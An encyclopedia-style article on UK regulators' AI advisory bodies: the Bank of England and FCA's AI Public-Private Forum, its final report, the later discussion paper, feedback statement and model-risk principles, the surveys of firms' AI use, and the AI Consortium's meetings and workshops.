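# The Bank of England's AI Consortium and its predecessor, the AI Public-Private Forum

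## The AI Public-Private Forum, 2019–2022

The AI Public-Private Forum was an advisory group on the use of artificial intelligence in UK financial services. The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority launched it on 12 October 2020, brought 21 outside experts together for a year of meetings, and published the group's final report on 17 February 2022. The Forum had no power to make rules. A successor, the AI Consortium, has met since May 2025.

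### The regulators and their interest in AI

The Bank of England (the Bank) is the UK's central bank, responsible for monetary and financial stability. Its Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) supervises the soundness of banks and insurers, essentially whether they could survive heavy losses. The Bank's Financial Policy Committee (FPC) looks for risks to the financial system as a whole and acts to reduce them. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), a separate body, regulates how financial firms treat customers and behave in markets. The PRA and the FCA both oversee high-street banks, so a single AI system at one of these banks can concern both regulators.

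The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Public-Private Forum final report* (2022) gives examples of how AI can harm customers, the firm that uses it, or the whole financial system. A lender's model may wrongly refuse someone a loan. An investment model may give bad advice to far more clients than a human adviser could in the same period. The firm may lose money on a poor credit algorithm or be fined for it. If many firms' trading systems rely on similar data and models, they may all buy or sell at once, which in an extreme case could cause a sudden crash.

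"AI" here mostly meant machine learning, in which statistical models learn patterns from data instead of following rules a programmer wrote. UK firms were already using such models for credit decisions, fraud detection, money-laundering checks and customer service. In most cases, a person still reviewed or approved what the system did (a "human in the loop").

### From Carney's speech to the launch

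Mark Carney, then Governor of the Bank, announced the plan for the forum at the Mansion House in London on 20 June 2019, as part of the Bank's response to a review of the future of finance. In *Enable, Empower, Ensure*, Carney (2019) promised a forum with the FCA that would discuss a survey of AI use in finance and "determine an appropriate supervisory approach". He was concerned that prediction fails when data or algorithms are biased, or when a situation has no precedent in past data, and that boards must then exercise judgement.

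The mandate that the two regulators wrote down in January 2020 was weaker. The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Public-Private Forum* terms of reference do not ask the group to determine anything. They give it three aims:

- to share information about the practical challenges of using AI in finance, the barriers to adopting it and the risks;
- to gather views on where principles, guidance or examples of good practice could help firms adopt it safely;
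- to consider whether the regulators would benefit from continuing industry input, and in what form.

The same document describes the Forum as independent of both regulators and says its output should not be taken as a sign of future policy. It limits the Forum's subjects to data, model risk and governance, and excludes data privacy, which is the responsibility of the Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator. The Forum was to last twelve months, hold at least four meetings, publish minutes of each and finish with a public document.

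Applications opened on 6 January 2020 and closed on 7 February. The pandemic then delayed the first meeting until October, according to A-Team Insight's *BoE and FCA Plan Report on Impact of AI in Financial Services*. All of the Forum's work took place online. The pandemic also gave the subject some urgency. In *Opening remarks at the launch of the Artificial Intelligence Public Private Forum*, Ramsden (2020) cited a Bank survey in which about 45% of responding banks and insurers expected AI and data science to matter more to them because of the crisis, and none expected them to matter less.

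The Forum's final report wrongly dates Carney's announcement to July 2019, and the Consortium's May 2025 minutes wrongly place the Forum in 2021.

### Members

The regulators had planned for about 15 members but chose 21 from more than 100 applications, after taking advice from an independent senior adviser to the PRA. Applicants needed experience of working with AI, preferably at an organisation that used it at scale, and had to describe one problem AI had caused there. The regulators also considered the balance of sectors, firm sizes and individuals.

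| Kind of organisation | Members in the final list |
|---|---|
| Banks | Capital One UK, Credit Suisse, National Australia Bank, Royal Bank of Canada, Starling Bank |
| Large technology companies | Amazon Web Services (two members), IBM UK, Microsoft UK, and a former Google employee |
| Smaller software companies | Datactics, MindBridge AI, Truera |
| Insurance and investment | Acadian Asset Management, Aviva, Royal London |
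| Payments and credit data | Experian, Mastercard, Visa |
| Research | The Alan Turing Institute, University College London |

Members sat as individuals and had a duty to further the interests of the whole market, not those of their employers. Two who had joined from HSBC and Standard Chartered kept their places when they changed jobs, which left nobody from the largest British banks. No consumer organisation had a member either, although the terms of reference had invited charities and other non-governmental organisations to apply. Almost every member worked for a company that used AI in finance or sold the technology, which could have biased their advice on regulation.

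Dave Ramsden, the Bank's Deputy Governor for Markets and Banking, co-chaired the Forum throughout. The terms of reference named Christopher Woolard as the FCA's co-chair, but Sheldon Mills had taken the role by the launch, and Jessica Rusu, the FCA's chief data officer, replaced Mills for the last meeting. Five public and industry bodies sent observers: the Treasury, the Information Commissioner's Office, the Office for Artificial Intelligence, the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, and the FICC Markets Standards Board, which writes voluntary standards for wholesale markets.

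### The four meetings

The first meeting, on 12 October 2020, set the agenda for the year. It took place under the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants report what someone said but not who said it. The Bank of England's minutes, *Artificial Intelligence Public-Private Forum* (2020), list six questions, on trends, lessons from other industries, barriers to adoption, risk management, accountability and what members most wanted from policy-makers. Members agreed that the many published sets of AI principles were sound but hard to apply, and asked for practical guidance with real examples. They did not agree on whether firms needed a separate framework for AI risk.

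The second meeting, on 26 February 2021, was about data. Members thought much of the trouble with data came from firms retrofitting old controls to new systems. According to the Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Public-Private Forum* (2021) minutes, they discussed the cost of cleaning unstructured data such as text and images, the doubtful origin and legality of some data from outside vendors, and the lack of an accepted way to audit AI. Workshops on data followed in March.

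On 15 June 2021 the group discussed model risk. Ramsden argued that AI differed from older modelling in its complexity, speed and scale, and that existing guidance, including the PRA's guidance on stress-testing models, suited models that stay fixed. The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Public-Private Forum* (2021) minutes record that the team that builds a model sometimes simplifies the source code before handing it to the review team, so the reviewers cannot reproduce the model actually in use. Members also complained that the European Commission's draft definition of AI was broad enough to cover ordinary regression, though they liked the Commission's narrow list of high-risk uses.

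The forum discussed governance last, on 1 October 2021. Members agreed that each firm needed a central body to set standards for AI, but disagreed about whether one senior manager should be responsible for it. The Bank of England's *Minutes of the Artificial Intelligence Public-Private Forum* (2021) also record that, when asked whether regulators should require firms to measure AI's effects on customers and markets, one member said "no", reasoning that firms have a natural incentive to use AI to cut costs. This reasoning is weak because a model can save a firm money while wrongly turning customers away. Another member wanted regulators to be clearer about the outcomes they expected. The final report was closer to that view but warned that outcome measures would be hard to enforce.

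More workshops followed the June and October meetings. Ramsden had said at the launch that the Forum would publish summaries of both its workshops and its meetings, but the FCA's *Artificial Intelligence Public-Private Forum* page lists minutes only for the four meetings.

### The final report: data

The Forum's February 2022 report is 46 pages long and follows the order of the meetings. It relies mainly on members' experience, contains few measurements, and rarely shows how many members held a given view. It is therefore a better guide to practitioners' concerns than to how common each problem was.

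Data comes first because faults in it carry through to the model. A machine-learning model learns only from its training data, and it will learn a gap or a bias there as readily as a real pattern. The Bank of England's *The AI Public-Private Forum* (2022) page says problems at this stage "can get baked in as model inputs". Later tuning may do little to help. The report argues that labelling a dataset consistently can improve a model's accuracy more than adjusting the model itself.

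The report argues that one of the main ways AI could worsen data quality problems is through firms' use of "alternative" data, which includes satellite images, biometrics, shopping patterns and other material that finance has not traditionally used. Firms often buy this data from vendors and cannot be sure how it was collected, whom it leaves out, or whether the vendor had the right to sell it. Existing standards did not address these problems. The main international standard for banks' risk data requires accuracy, completeness and timeliness, but does not require the data to be representative of the people to whom the firm will apply the model. Members proposed "data cards", short structured documents that would accompany a dataset and describe its contents.

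The report's suggested good practices for firms include tracking data as it flows into, through and out of the organisation, documenting where each model's data came from, and auditing data regularly.

### The final report: model risk

Model risk is the risk of loss or harm from decisions based on a model that is wrong or misused. Banks managed it long before AI, and the members thought most of AI's risks were old ones. The main change was in complexity, which they called the key challenge.

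AI makes validation, the checking of a model before and during its use, more difficult. Traditionally, a validator studies a model's documentation and inputs, tests its results, and repeats the review after a quarter or a year. An AI model may have so many inputs, interacting in such complex ways, that no one can follow how they combine or tell from inspecting them how the model will behave. Members therefore leaned towards monitoring a model's outputs and performance instead. But outputs were also growing more complex, from yes-or-no answers to descriptions and images.

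Some models also keep learning from live data. Each change may be tiny, and there was no clear guidance on how many add up to a new model that needs fresh approval. Full approval takes time and money, so firms sometimes set a high threshold for requiring it. Most AI in UK finance was still static in 2022, however, so this was mainly a concern about the future. Static models have a related problem called drift, in which their predictions get worse as the world changes. Members had seen this when Covid-19 altered how customers behaved.

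Explainability is the degree to which people can understand why an AI system produced a given output. According to the report, the right explanation depends on who needs it. A data scientist may want SHAP values, which use a method from game theory to divide a prediction among the inputs according to how much each contributed. A customer needs to know which facts affected the result and what to do about them. The report suggests that where no good explanation exists, a firm should at least be able to explain its safeguards. Members were wary of fixed rules about how much explanation each use requires, which might raise confidence but might also block useful products.

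The suggested practices include a complete inventory of AI applications in use and in development, and regular assessments of their performance. Firms should also be able to show why they chose an AI system over something simpler that gives similar results.

### The final report: governance

AI can take decisions with little or no human judgement, which makes it harder to apply rules that assume a person decided. The UK's Senior Managers and Certification Regime makes named executives personally accountable for parts of a firm's business. The report proposes that a central body set standards for the whole firm, and that the executive in charge of each business area answer for the decisions that area's models produce. It leaves open whether one person should hold overall responsibility, a question on which participants in the October meeting had disagreed.

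Firms also rely on "three lines of defence". The business unit manages its own risks, an independent risk department checks it, and internal audit checks both. AI weakens this arrangement because the people who understand the models tend to work in the business unit, and risk and audit staff struggle to challenge models they do not understand. Closer cooperation would spread the expertise, but those staff might lose their independence. The report does not resolve this problem, but it recommends early contact between data scientists and risk teams "while maintaining independent challenge", a central committee to oversee AI, and training for staff across the firm.

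The members noted that deleting sensitive characteristics from a dataset is not enough to ensure fairness, because other variables can stand in for them. They also pointed out that "fairness" has many definitions and that choosing among them is often a business decision.

### A credit-scoring model at all three levels

Suppose a bank assesses credit-card applications using logistic regression, a simple and well-understood statistical method, and then switches to gradient-boosted decision trees. This method adds together many small trees, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. The Bank of England's final report puts the possible gain in predictive power at up to 10%. With such a gain, the bank would earn more and fewer applicants would get the wrong decision.

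Problems may start with the data. During the pandemic many borrowers deferred payments, but credit bureau records did not show the deferrals. A model trained on those records could classify some struggling borrowers as reliable. Adding telecoms or social media data may also introduce proxies for ethnicity or another protected characteristic.

The error is hard to see at the model level, because the new model will pass if the bank tests it on records with the same flaw. The fault appears only later, when borrowers default more often than predicted, which is why the report emphasises monitoring after launch. The report also advises firms to keep a simple backup. In this case, the bank could return to the old regression while it retrains the trees. If a rejected applicant asks for reasons, the bank must turn the combined output of many trees into a short list of the factors that mattered most.

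Under the report's scheme, the executive responsible for lending, such as the head of credit, answers for the mistake even if an outside vendor supplied the model, since vendors usually pass liability to the client by contract. Using AI for lending can also conflict with international capital rules, which require a bank to use the same models for lending decisions as for calculating its capital. Some banks had moved to AI only for lending decisions. If several lenders trained their models on the same flawed records, they would also suffer losses at the same time, and a fault in one dataset would become a concern for the FPC.

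Retail lending was still not fully automated in 2022, partly because firms needed human oversight to meet the FCA's principle of treating customers fairly.

### What the report asked for, and what it disclaimed

The members mainly asked regulators to clarify how existing rules apply to AI. They wanted guidance that described outcomes, used case studies and wasn't too prescriptive, and they asked regulators to identify the riskiest uses and to coordinate with each other at home and abroad. Their most specific proposal was that the Bank and the FCA consider rules on model risk like the US Federal Reserve's SR 11-7 guidance, which some UK banks were already using as a template because UK guidance was unclear. The report also suggested an industry consortium to develop common standards, a body to certify AI practitioners, and continued public-private meetings that would include civil society.

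The report was not binding. According to its disclaimer, it gives the members' personal views, not those of their employers, the Bank or the FCA, and does not indicate future policy. The disclaimer does not cover the account of how the Forum came about or the foreword, which Ramsden and Rusu signed. In the foreword, the regulators made their only firm commitment, which was to publish a discussion paper later in 2022 on whether they could manage AI by extending the existing rules or needed a new approach.

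## Discussion paper, feedback statement and surveys of firms, from 2022

In October 2022 the regulators published the discussion paper they had promised, and a year later they summarised the replies. Neither document proposed any rules. Between the two, the PRA issued SS1/23, a supervisory statement on how banks should manage model risk, which came close to what the Forum's members had asked for. The regulators have also surveyed firms four times, most recently in 2026.

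### The discussion paper, DP5/22

The Bank of England, the PRA and the FCA wrote *DP5/22* (2022) together. They present it as a response to the Forum's final report, which had convinced them that firms wanted regulators to help them adopt AI safely. They were also responding to the government, which in July 2022 had proposed six principles for regulating AI in every sector, including fairness, explainability and a route to redress.

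The paper put 19 questions to firms, technology companies, academics and civil society, beginning with whether regulators should define AI. A rule that applies only to AI needs a definition, so this was partly a question about whether to write such rules. The regulators had earlier described AI informally as computer systems able to do tasks that used to require human intelligence. That description would be hard to use in a rulebook because it arguably covers spreadsheets.

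The regulators then asked which benefits and risks they should prioritise. They grouped the risks by their own legal objectives. The risks included those to customers, firms and markets that the Forum had described, along with collusion between firms and the exploitation of consumers' behavioural biases.

Twelve of the 19 questions were about whether existing rules were enough. The regulators wanted to know which rules needed clarifying, which they could extend to cover AI better, and which hindered safe adoption. They said they generally preferred "technology-neutral" rules, which neither require nor forbid a particular technology, but had made exceptions before, such as guidance on cloud computing. They also worried that complex rules would favour large firms, which can afford more compliance staff.

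To help people answer, the paper set out how existing law already applied to AI. The main parts were as follows.

| Concern | Existing rules | What they mean for a firm using AI |
|---|---|---|
| Data quality | BCBS 239, an international standard for large banks | Risk data must be accurate, complete, timely and adaptable |
| Personal data | UK GDPR and the Data Protection Act 2018 | The firm must have a lawful basis for using personal data, including in training |
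| Discrimination | Equality Act 2010 | Decisions made with AI must not discriminate unlawfully |
| Models | PRA statements on model risk | Banks must control how they develop, validate and review certain models |
| Accountability | Senior Managers and Certification Regime | Named executives answer for their areas, whether or not AI makes the decisions |
| Outside suppliers | PRA and FCA guidance on outsourcing | The firm remains responsible for work it buys in |

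According to the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Appendices to Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2022), global systemically important banks are expected to comply with BCBS 239, but national supervisors are only encouraged to extend it to domestic systemically important banks. A small lender could therefore use the same credit model as a global bank and face fewer specific data requirements. Other regulators, the Information Commissioner's Office and the Equality and Human Rights Commission, oversee the data protection and equality laws in the table, so the Bank and the FCA could not clarify those laws alone.

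The appendices also compare approaches abroad. The European Union was drafting an AI law for all sectors that would have classed only one use in finance, credit scoring, as high-risk. Singapore's financial regulator had issued principles for finance and then worked with firms on applying them. The European Banking Authority and several US agencies had instead asked whether their existing rules still worked, much as the UK regulators were now doing.

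### The replies, FS2/23

The discussion closed on 10 February 2023, and the regulators published their feedback statement on 26 October, according to the FCA (2023). They had received 54 responses.

Most respondents opposed a legal definition of AI. They thought it would go out of date quickly, would cover too much or too little, and might tempt firms to design systems that fell just outside it. UK Finance (2023), the trade body for banks, replied that firms would need a definition if there were an "AI rulebook", but doubted that a rulebook was the best way to manage the risks.

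On risk, respondents wanted regulators to concentrate on what happens to consumers, particularly vulnerable ones, but were less sure how to measure it. The Bank of England's *FS2/23* lists six statistical measures of fairness that respondents suggested, and notes that they rest on different ideas of fairness. Demographic parity, for example, requires a lender to approve the same share of applicants from each group. Equalised odds requires that applicants who would repay have the same chance of approval in every group, and that applicants who would default do too. If one group defaults more often than another, a useful model can't satisfy both measures. One respondent concluded that regulators needed to work out with industry which measure suits which situation.

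On the existing rules, the main answers were:

- **Barriers.** Many respondents saw no regulatory barriers to safe adoption. Those who did mostly blamed data protection law. One pointed out that a person's right to have data erased may extend to data used to train a model, and developers have only a limited ability to remove it afterwards.
- **Governance.** Most thought firms' existing structures were sufficient or that firms were already adapting them.
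- **A senior manager for AI.** Most opposed creating a new formal responsibility for AI and giving it to one executive. They argued that AI had too many uses within a firm for one person to oversee, and that existing roles already covered it. A minority thought a named person would make accountability meaningful.
- **Guidance.** Most wanted practical help with the phrase "reasonable steps". A senior manager can face penalties for a breach in their area if they did not take reasonable steps to prevent it, and it is unclear what those steps are when a model makes the decisions.
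- **Data.** Most thought data regulation had gaps, and many wanted the authorities to align their definitions.

Like the Forum's members, respondents mostly wanted to keep the existing rules but have much more explanation of how to follow them. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because many replies came from the same kinds of organisations that had been represented on the Forum, and executives have an interest in avoiding a new personal liability. The feedback statement also mostly describes opinion with words such as "most", "some" and "several", so readers can seldom tell how large a majority was.

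The regulators did not say which side they agreed with. The feedback statement summarises opinions and contains no policy proposals. It therefore left open whether AI needed a new approach, the question Ramsden and Rusu had raised in the Forum's report.

### SS1/23 and model risk

The PRA had meanwhile dealt with one part of that question. In June 2022, four months after the Forum reported, it consulted on principles for model risk management. It published the final version as SS1/23 in May 2023, and this took effect in May 2024. A supervisory statement tells firms what supervisors expect. It is not a rule, but supervisors can act if a bank falls short.

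SS1/23 has five principles:

1. **Identification and classification.** A bank should decide what counts as a model, keep an inventory of its models, and sort them into tiers according to how much they matter and how complex they are.
2. **Governance.** The board should approve a framework for managing model risk across the bank, and a named senior manager should be responsible for it.
3. **Development, implementation and use.** The bank should set standards for the data, design, testing and documentation of its models.
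4. **Independent validation.** People who did not build a model should check it before use and keep checking it afterwards.
5. **Mitigation.** The bank should have ways to limit the harm when a model performs poorly, for instance by restricting its use or adjusting its results.

The principles cover AI because SS1/23 defines a model, roughly, as any quantitative method that uses statistical, economic, financial or mathematical techniques to turn inputs into outputs, either of which may be qualitative. This definition includes neural networks as well as regressions, so the PRA did not have to say which models count as AI. When a bank assesses a model's complexity to assign it to a tier, it can consider how hard the model is to explain, whether it uses unstructured data, and whether its data or design may have introduced bias. AI models that raise these concerns need closer scrutiny.

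In the earlier example, a bank replaces a logistic regression with gradient-boosted trees to assess credit-card applications. Under SS1/23, the bank adds the new model to its inventory, probably in a high tier because it affects many customers and is harder to interpret than the old one. Independent validators test the model and track its predictions against actual defaults. If defaults exceed its predictions, the bank can tighten its lending limits or return to the regression. SS1/23 does less to protect an applicant whom the model wrongly rejects, because the PRA is concerned with whether the bank is sound. The treatment of customers falls mainly under the FCA's Consumer Duty, which since July 2023 has required firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers.

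The statement applies only to banks, building societies and large investment firms that have permission to use their own models to calculate their capital requirements. It does not apply to insurers, to smaller banks without that permission, or to lenders that only the FCA regulates.

The Forum had asked the regulators to consider guidance like the US Federal Reserve's SR 11-7, and SS1/23 closely resembles SR 11-7. However, the PRA was building on similar principles it had issued for stress-testing models in 2018, so it might have published SS1/23 without the Forum. Respondents to DP5/22 generally thought the principles in SS1/23 sufficient for AI but wanted some points clarified.

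On 22 April 2024 the Bank and the PRA responded to the government's 2023 white paper with a letter on their approach to AI, and the FCA published its own account the same day. They planned to keep relying on existing rules. Hogan Lovells' *UK* concluded that firms were unlikely to face prescriptive rules specifically on AI for the foreseeable future.

### The surveys of firms

The Bank and the FCA surveyed firms about AI in 2019, 2022, 2024 and 2026. The first two surveys covered machine learning, and the later two covered AI more broadly.

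| Year | Firms responding | Share already using the technology | Share of uses supplied by third parties |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 106 | about two-thirds | not comparable |
| 2022 | 71 | 58% | 17% |
| 2024 | 118 | 75% | 33% |
| 2026 | 196, of which 105 answered in full | 86% | 39% |

The purpose of the 2019 survey was to find out how widely firms used machine learning. Firms did not generally see regulation as a barrier, although some wanted more guidance. The Forum used the results in its work.

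The regulators published the 2022 survey in the same month as DP5/22. A further 14% of firms were planning to use machine learning, and respondents expected the number of applications to grow 3.5 times within three years. Almost half said that PRA or FCA rules constrained their use of machine learning, and a quarter attributed this to a lack of clarity. By contrast, many respondents to DP5/22 saw no barriers. The two findings may not conflict, because a rule can constrain a firm without preventing safe adoption.

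### The 2024 survey

The third survey came out on 21 November 2024 and was the first to ask about generative AI. Of the 118 respondents, 50 were UK banks, 19 were insurers and 18 were international banks. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) reports that 75% of firms were using AI and another 10% planned to within three years. The typical firm had nine use cases, while the median was 39 at the largest UK banks and 49 at the largest international ones.

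Most of this was still fairly conventional machine learning. Gradient boosting, the method in the credit-card example, accounted for 32% of use cases. Foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots, accounted for 17%. Firms rated 62% of their use cases as low in materiality and 16% as high, where materiality means the effect on the business or its customers.

The survey also found that about 55% of AI use cases involved some automated decision-making, but only 2% were fully autonomous. Humans were still commonly involved in critical or ambiguous decisions.

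Among firms using AI, 84% had a person accountable for their AI framework. But among firms using or planning to use AI, 46% said they had only a "partial understanding" of the AI they used, while 34% claimed a complete one. They mostly attributed their partial understanding to models bought from other companies. This is awkward for a policy that relies on senior managers and independent validators to challenge models.

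Data protection was the largest regulatory constraint, as it had been in the replies to DP5/22. About 23% of firms called it a large constraint, compared with 5% for the Consumer Duty and other conduct rules.

### The 2026 survey

The fourth survey was open in July 2026, and the regulators published the results on 26 October in the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026). The survey's main new subject was agentic AI, meaning systems that carry out multi-step tasks and take actions with limited human direction.

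DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports that, of the 105 firms that answered in full, 80% had deployed agents and another 14% planned to within a year. Most agents had narrow powers. Some 80% of these firms used agents to support human decisions, 46% had agents that could act within fixed rules, and 22% had agents that needed human approval for certain actions. Only 2% had agents with broad autonomy. The categories overlap because a firm can have several agents.

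Coding and office work were the most common uses. About 16% of firms used agents to communicate with customers automatically. No more than 9% used or planned to use them for any of the most sensitive tasks, such as making trades, starting payments or approving outcomes for customers. While 94% of firms had firm-wide AI policies, principles or standards, only around half reported ongoing monitoring, and similar shares reported periodic reviews or tests for data leakage.

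The 2% figure for autonomy in 2024 is a share of use cases, while the 2% figure in 2026 is a share of firms, equal to about two of the 105. A firm with hundreds of AI systems would count towards the 2026 figure if just one of its agents had broad autonomy. The surveys therefore do not show whether autonomous systems became more common between the two dates.

### Comparing the surveys

The rise from 58% to 75% to 86% is also only a rough guide, because the samples were not random. Chance alone would be unlikely to produce increases this large in random samples, but here a different mix of respondents would also have changed the average. In 2024, 95% of insurers used AI, compared with 57% of financial market infrastructure firms, such as exchanges and payment systems. The surveys also appear to show a fall from about two-thirds in 2019 to 58% in 2022, though few people think firms were abandoning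 machine learning in that period. DIGIT reports that the regulators warned against comparing the 2026 results directly with earlier ones.

Firms interested in AI may also be more likely to reply. *Keeping an eye on AI in financial services* (Berchem, 2026), a law firm's notice issued while the 2026 survey was open, encouraged all firms to take part. The UK government's *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan* cites a separate government survey from early 2025, which found that 21% of firms in finance and real estate had adopted AI, far below the 75% the Bank and the FCA had recently reported. The gap is partly due to the government survey's inclusion of estate agents and partly to firm size, since large firms adopt AI more often and many of them respond to the Bank and the FCA. The regulators' figure is more useful for judging risks at large institutions, while the government's is more useful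 for judging how far AI has spread among ordinary firms.

High-materiality systems reportedly fell from 16% of the total in 2024 to 7% in 2026, although their number rose. If so, the number of low-stakes systems grew even faster, and the total that firms reported must have more than doubled (16 ÷ 7 ≈ 2.3). The larger sample may account for some of this growth.

The clearest risk in the 2026 results is firms' reliance on suppliers. Third parties provided 39% of all systems but 53% of the high-materiality ones, up from 35% in 2024. The three largest providers also held 79% of firms' cloud and computing relationships. A fault at one of them could therefore affect many firms at once, and a bank cannot prevent that by validating its own models. In *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* (Wraight, 2026), the technology trade body techUK argued that sovereignty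 depended on control and choice. Choice is limited when so few companies supply the computing. In addition, 34% of respondents told the regulators that limited transparency constrained their use of third-party AI.

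## The AI Consortium: membership, meetings and workshops, 2024–2026

The Forum's members had asked for public-private meetings to continue, but the Bank did not announce a successor until September 2024, more than two and a half years after their report. The AI Consortium launched on 2 May 2025. It has since held four minuted meetings and run four workshops. The workshops cover reliance on a few AI suppliers, the spread of AI-driven shocks between firms, novel uses of AI, and explainability in generative AI.

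### A Bank initiative that the FCA joined

The Consortium began as the Bank's own project. The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium membership call for interest* (2024) named Sarah Breeden, the Deputy Governor for Financial Stability, as the only chair, and one of the group's aims was to inform the Bank's approach to AI. A law firm's notice dated 25 September, A&O Shearman's *Bank of England Establishes Artificial Intelligence Consortium* (2024), also describes the Bank alone as inviting members. By the launch, the FCA had become a co-chair, and the aims covered both regulators' approaches. This brought the treatment of customers more clearly within the group's scope.

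Applications closed on 8 November 2024. The Bank wanted about 30 members with first-hand experience of working with AI and enough time for four meetings a year plus workshops. It preferred but did not require an understanding of policy. Applicants described their suitability in up to 500 words and proposed a topic for discussion in up to 250.

### Terms of reference

The Consortium aims to identify how UK finance uses or could use AI, discuss the benefits and risks, and inform the regulators' approach. It does not consider the regulators' own use of AI. Under the Bank of England's terms of reference, it cannot make decisions, and neither regulator has to act on anything it discusses or produces.

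Members are unpaid and sit in a personal capacity. They should speak for their part of the industry as a whole, and a member who steps down cannot automatically pass the seat to a colleague. Members must declare any financial or other interest that could create a conflict, and the co-chairs decide how to handle any conflict. Some conflicts are hard to avoid, as when an employee of a cloud company discusses whether banks depend too heavily on cloud companies. Meetings take place under the Chatham House Rule, so outsiders cannot tell from the minutes whether a view on suppliers came from a bank or a supplier.

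The Consortium's members propose the subjects of its workshops, whereas the regulators chose the Forum's subjects. The co-chairs and the secretariat check that a proposal is within scope and feasible. If the membership agrees, whoever proposed it leads the workshop, which should last three to six months. Most of the work happens between workshop meetings. Members may bring in experts from their own organisations, and at least one member of the secretariat attends each meeting to keep it on topic.

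The Bank publishes a summary of each Consortium meeting, usually about two months later. Under the terms of reference, the regulators did not expect to publish the workshops' outputs, but members could do so with permission.

### Members and observers

The Consortium had 26 members at its launch and 26 again in June 2026, counting those who sent apologies.

| Kind of organisation | Members in June 2026 |
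|---|---|
| Banks and building societies | Allica Bank, Commerzbank, Goldman Sachs, HSBC, JP Morgan, Lloyds Banking Group, Nationwide, Santander, Starling Bank |
| Insurance and pensions | esure, Pension Insurance Corp |
| Payments and currency management | Mastercard, MillTech |
| Market infrastructure and data | Bloomberg, London Stock Exchange Group |
| Large technology companies | Amazon Web Services, Microsoft |
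| Smaller technology companies | Axyon AI, Fluency, Holistic AI |
| Universities and research | The Alan Turing Institute, Bayes Business School, University of Surrey |
| Trade body | techUK |
| Independent | Two members, formerly of Revolut and Schroders |

The Consortium includes HSBC and Lloyds, whereas the Forum had no members from the largest British banks by the time it ended. Most members run data, AI or risk teams, but the Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium List of participants* includes one from Amazon Web Services who headed the company's public policy work on financial services. Another member, Harriet Rees of Starling Bank, became one of the government's AI Champions for Financial Services in early 2026.

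Members from Lloyds, JP Morgan and Visa had left by October 2025. New members from Lloyds, JP Morgan and Mastercard had joined by February 2026, so Lloyds and JP Morgan were still represented despite the rule against passing on seats.

No consumer organisation is represented in the Consortium, although the call for applications invited non-governmental organisations and think tanks to apply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which develop many of the most capable models, are not represented either. The absence of consumer organisations may have affected the choice of workshop subjects. Members raised biased credit scoring at the first meeting, but none of the four workshops is mainly about fairness to customers.

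The Treasury, the Information Commissioner's Office, the communications regulator Ofcom and the Competition and Markets Authority have sent or nominated observers. Observers do not set the agenda, and they speak only when the co-chairs invite them to.

### The four meetings

At the launch meeting on 2 May 2025, members split into groups to suggest topics. According to the Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2025) for that meeting, they worried about reliance on outside suppliers, fraud, cyberattacks, and generative AI putting misleading information into markets. Several asked the regulators to coordinate with their counterparts in other sectors and countries. The members planned to meet online in July to settle the workshop topics, but the Bank counts the October meeting as the consortium's second.

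That meeting, at which the workshops presented their problem statements, was held on 24 October 2025 and was the first in person. The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2025) for October also record a discussion of small language models, which may protect data better and be easier to evaluate than large ones but can do less. Breeden announced that Sarah Pritchard, the FCA's co-chair, had become its deputy chief executive and would hand over the co-chair role to David Geale, the FCA's executive director for payments and digital finance.

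Geale first co-chaired a meeting on 9 February 2026, when members heard updates from the workshops and discussed whether firms were making money from AI. The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) for February describe most current uses as low in both risk and return, with the prospect that firms would move to riskier uses for higher returns. Members thought smaller firms were quicker to adopt AI and more willing to buy it from suppliers, but might struggle to build the governance and skills to match.

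The workshops presented near-complete analysis on 3 June 2026. According to the Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) for June, much of the remaining discussion was about recent advances such as Mythos, an Anthropic model with strong cybersecurity abilities. Some members feared that AI was developing faster than firms could govern it, and one suggestion was to standardise how firms report AI incidents so that they could learn from each other's failures. The following month the Bank launched a separate group for large UK banks and market infrastructure firms to share experience of using advanced AI for cyber defence. The Bank of England's *Frontier AI Information Sharing Forum (FAISF)* (2026) page describes the group as complementing the Consortium.

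### Concentration among AI providers

In October 2025 the concentration workshop identified five areas of risk: reliance on a few outside providers, disruption from model updates, limited computing capacity, the need for minimum standards for suppliers, and a shortage of skilled people in the UK. AI agents could increase reliance on outside providers because they typically run on models and infrastructure from the same few companies.

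Updates are one way firms lose control. A bank tests and approves a supplier's model, and the supplier then changes it, often at short notice. The bank may not be able to see what has changed or how it affects performance, and its approval applies to a version it no longer uses. The supplier's other customers may be in the same position on the same day, so a problem for one bank could also be a problem for the financial system.

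By June the workshop had surveyed people in its members' professional network. It concluded that concentration results from the nature of the AI business, particularly in models and computing, where firms have few alternatives. A survey of members' contacts is weak evidence by itself, but this result fits the regulators' 2026 survey, which found heavy dependence on three providers. The workshop also found that firms relied more on software as a service, where the supplier runs the model and the firm connects to it, than on models they hosted themselves, which can be easier to replace.

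Workshop participants were most concerned about suppliers that support "important business services", whose disruption could threaten financial stability or a firm's soundness. They wanted a shared picture of firms' AI suppliers, building on work by the Cross Market Operational Resilience Group, through which firms and authorities prepare for disruption. They also discussed training programmes in running and governing language models, and developing skills outside London. These measures could help firms manage their dependence on suppliers but would not give them more suppliers to choose from.

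### AI-accelerated contagion

Contagion is the spread of losses or faults from one firm to others. Participants in the October 2025 workshop on contagion named three causes: firms trading on similar models and data, dependence on a few critical suppliers, and widespread use of the same or similar models, even when firms buy them from different vendors.

The last of these is the least obvious. Suppose several banks buy fraud-detection tools from different vendors, who all built them on the same model. If that model misreads a certain kind of payment, every bank makes the same mistake at the same time. A bank that used two vendors for safety might gain little. The members' own example was that if many firms write software with the same AI model, their programs become similar and may share faults.

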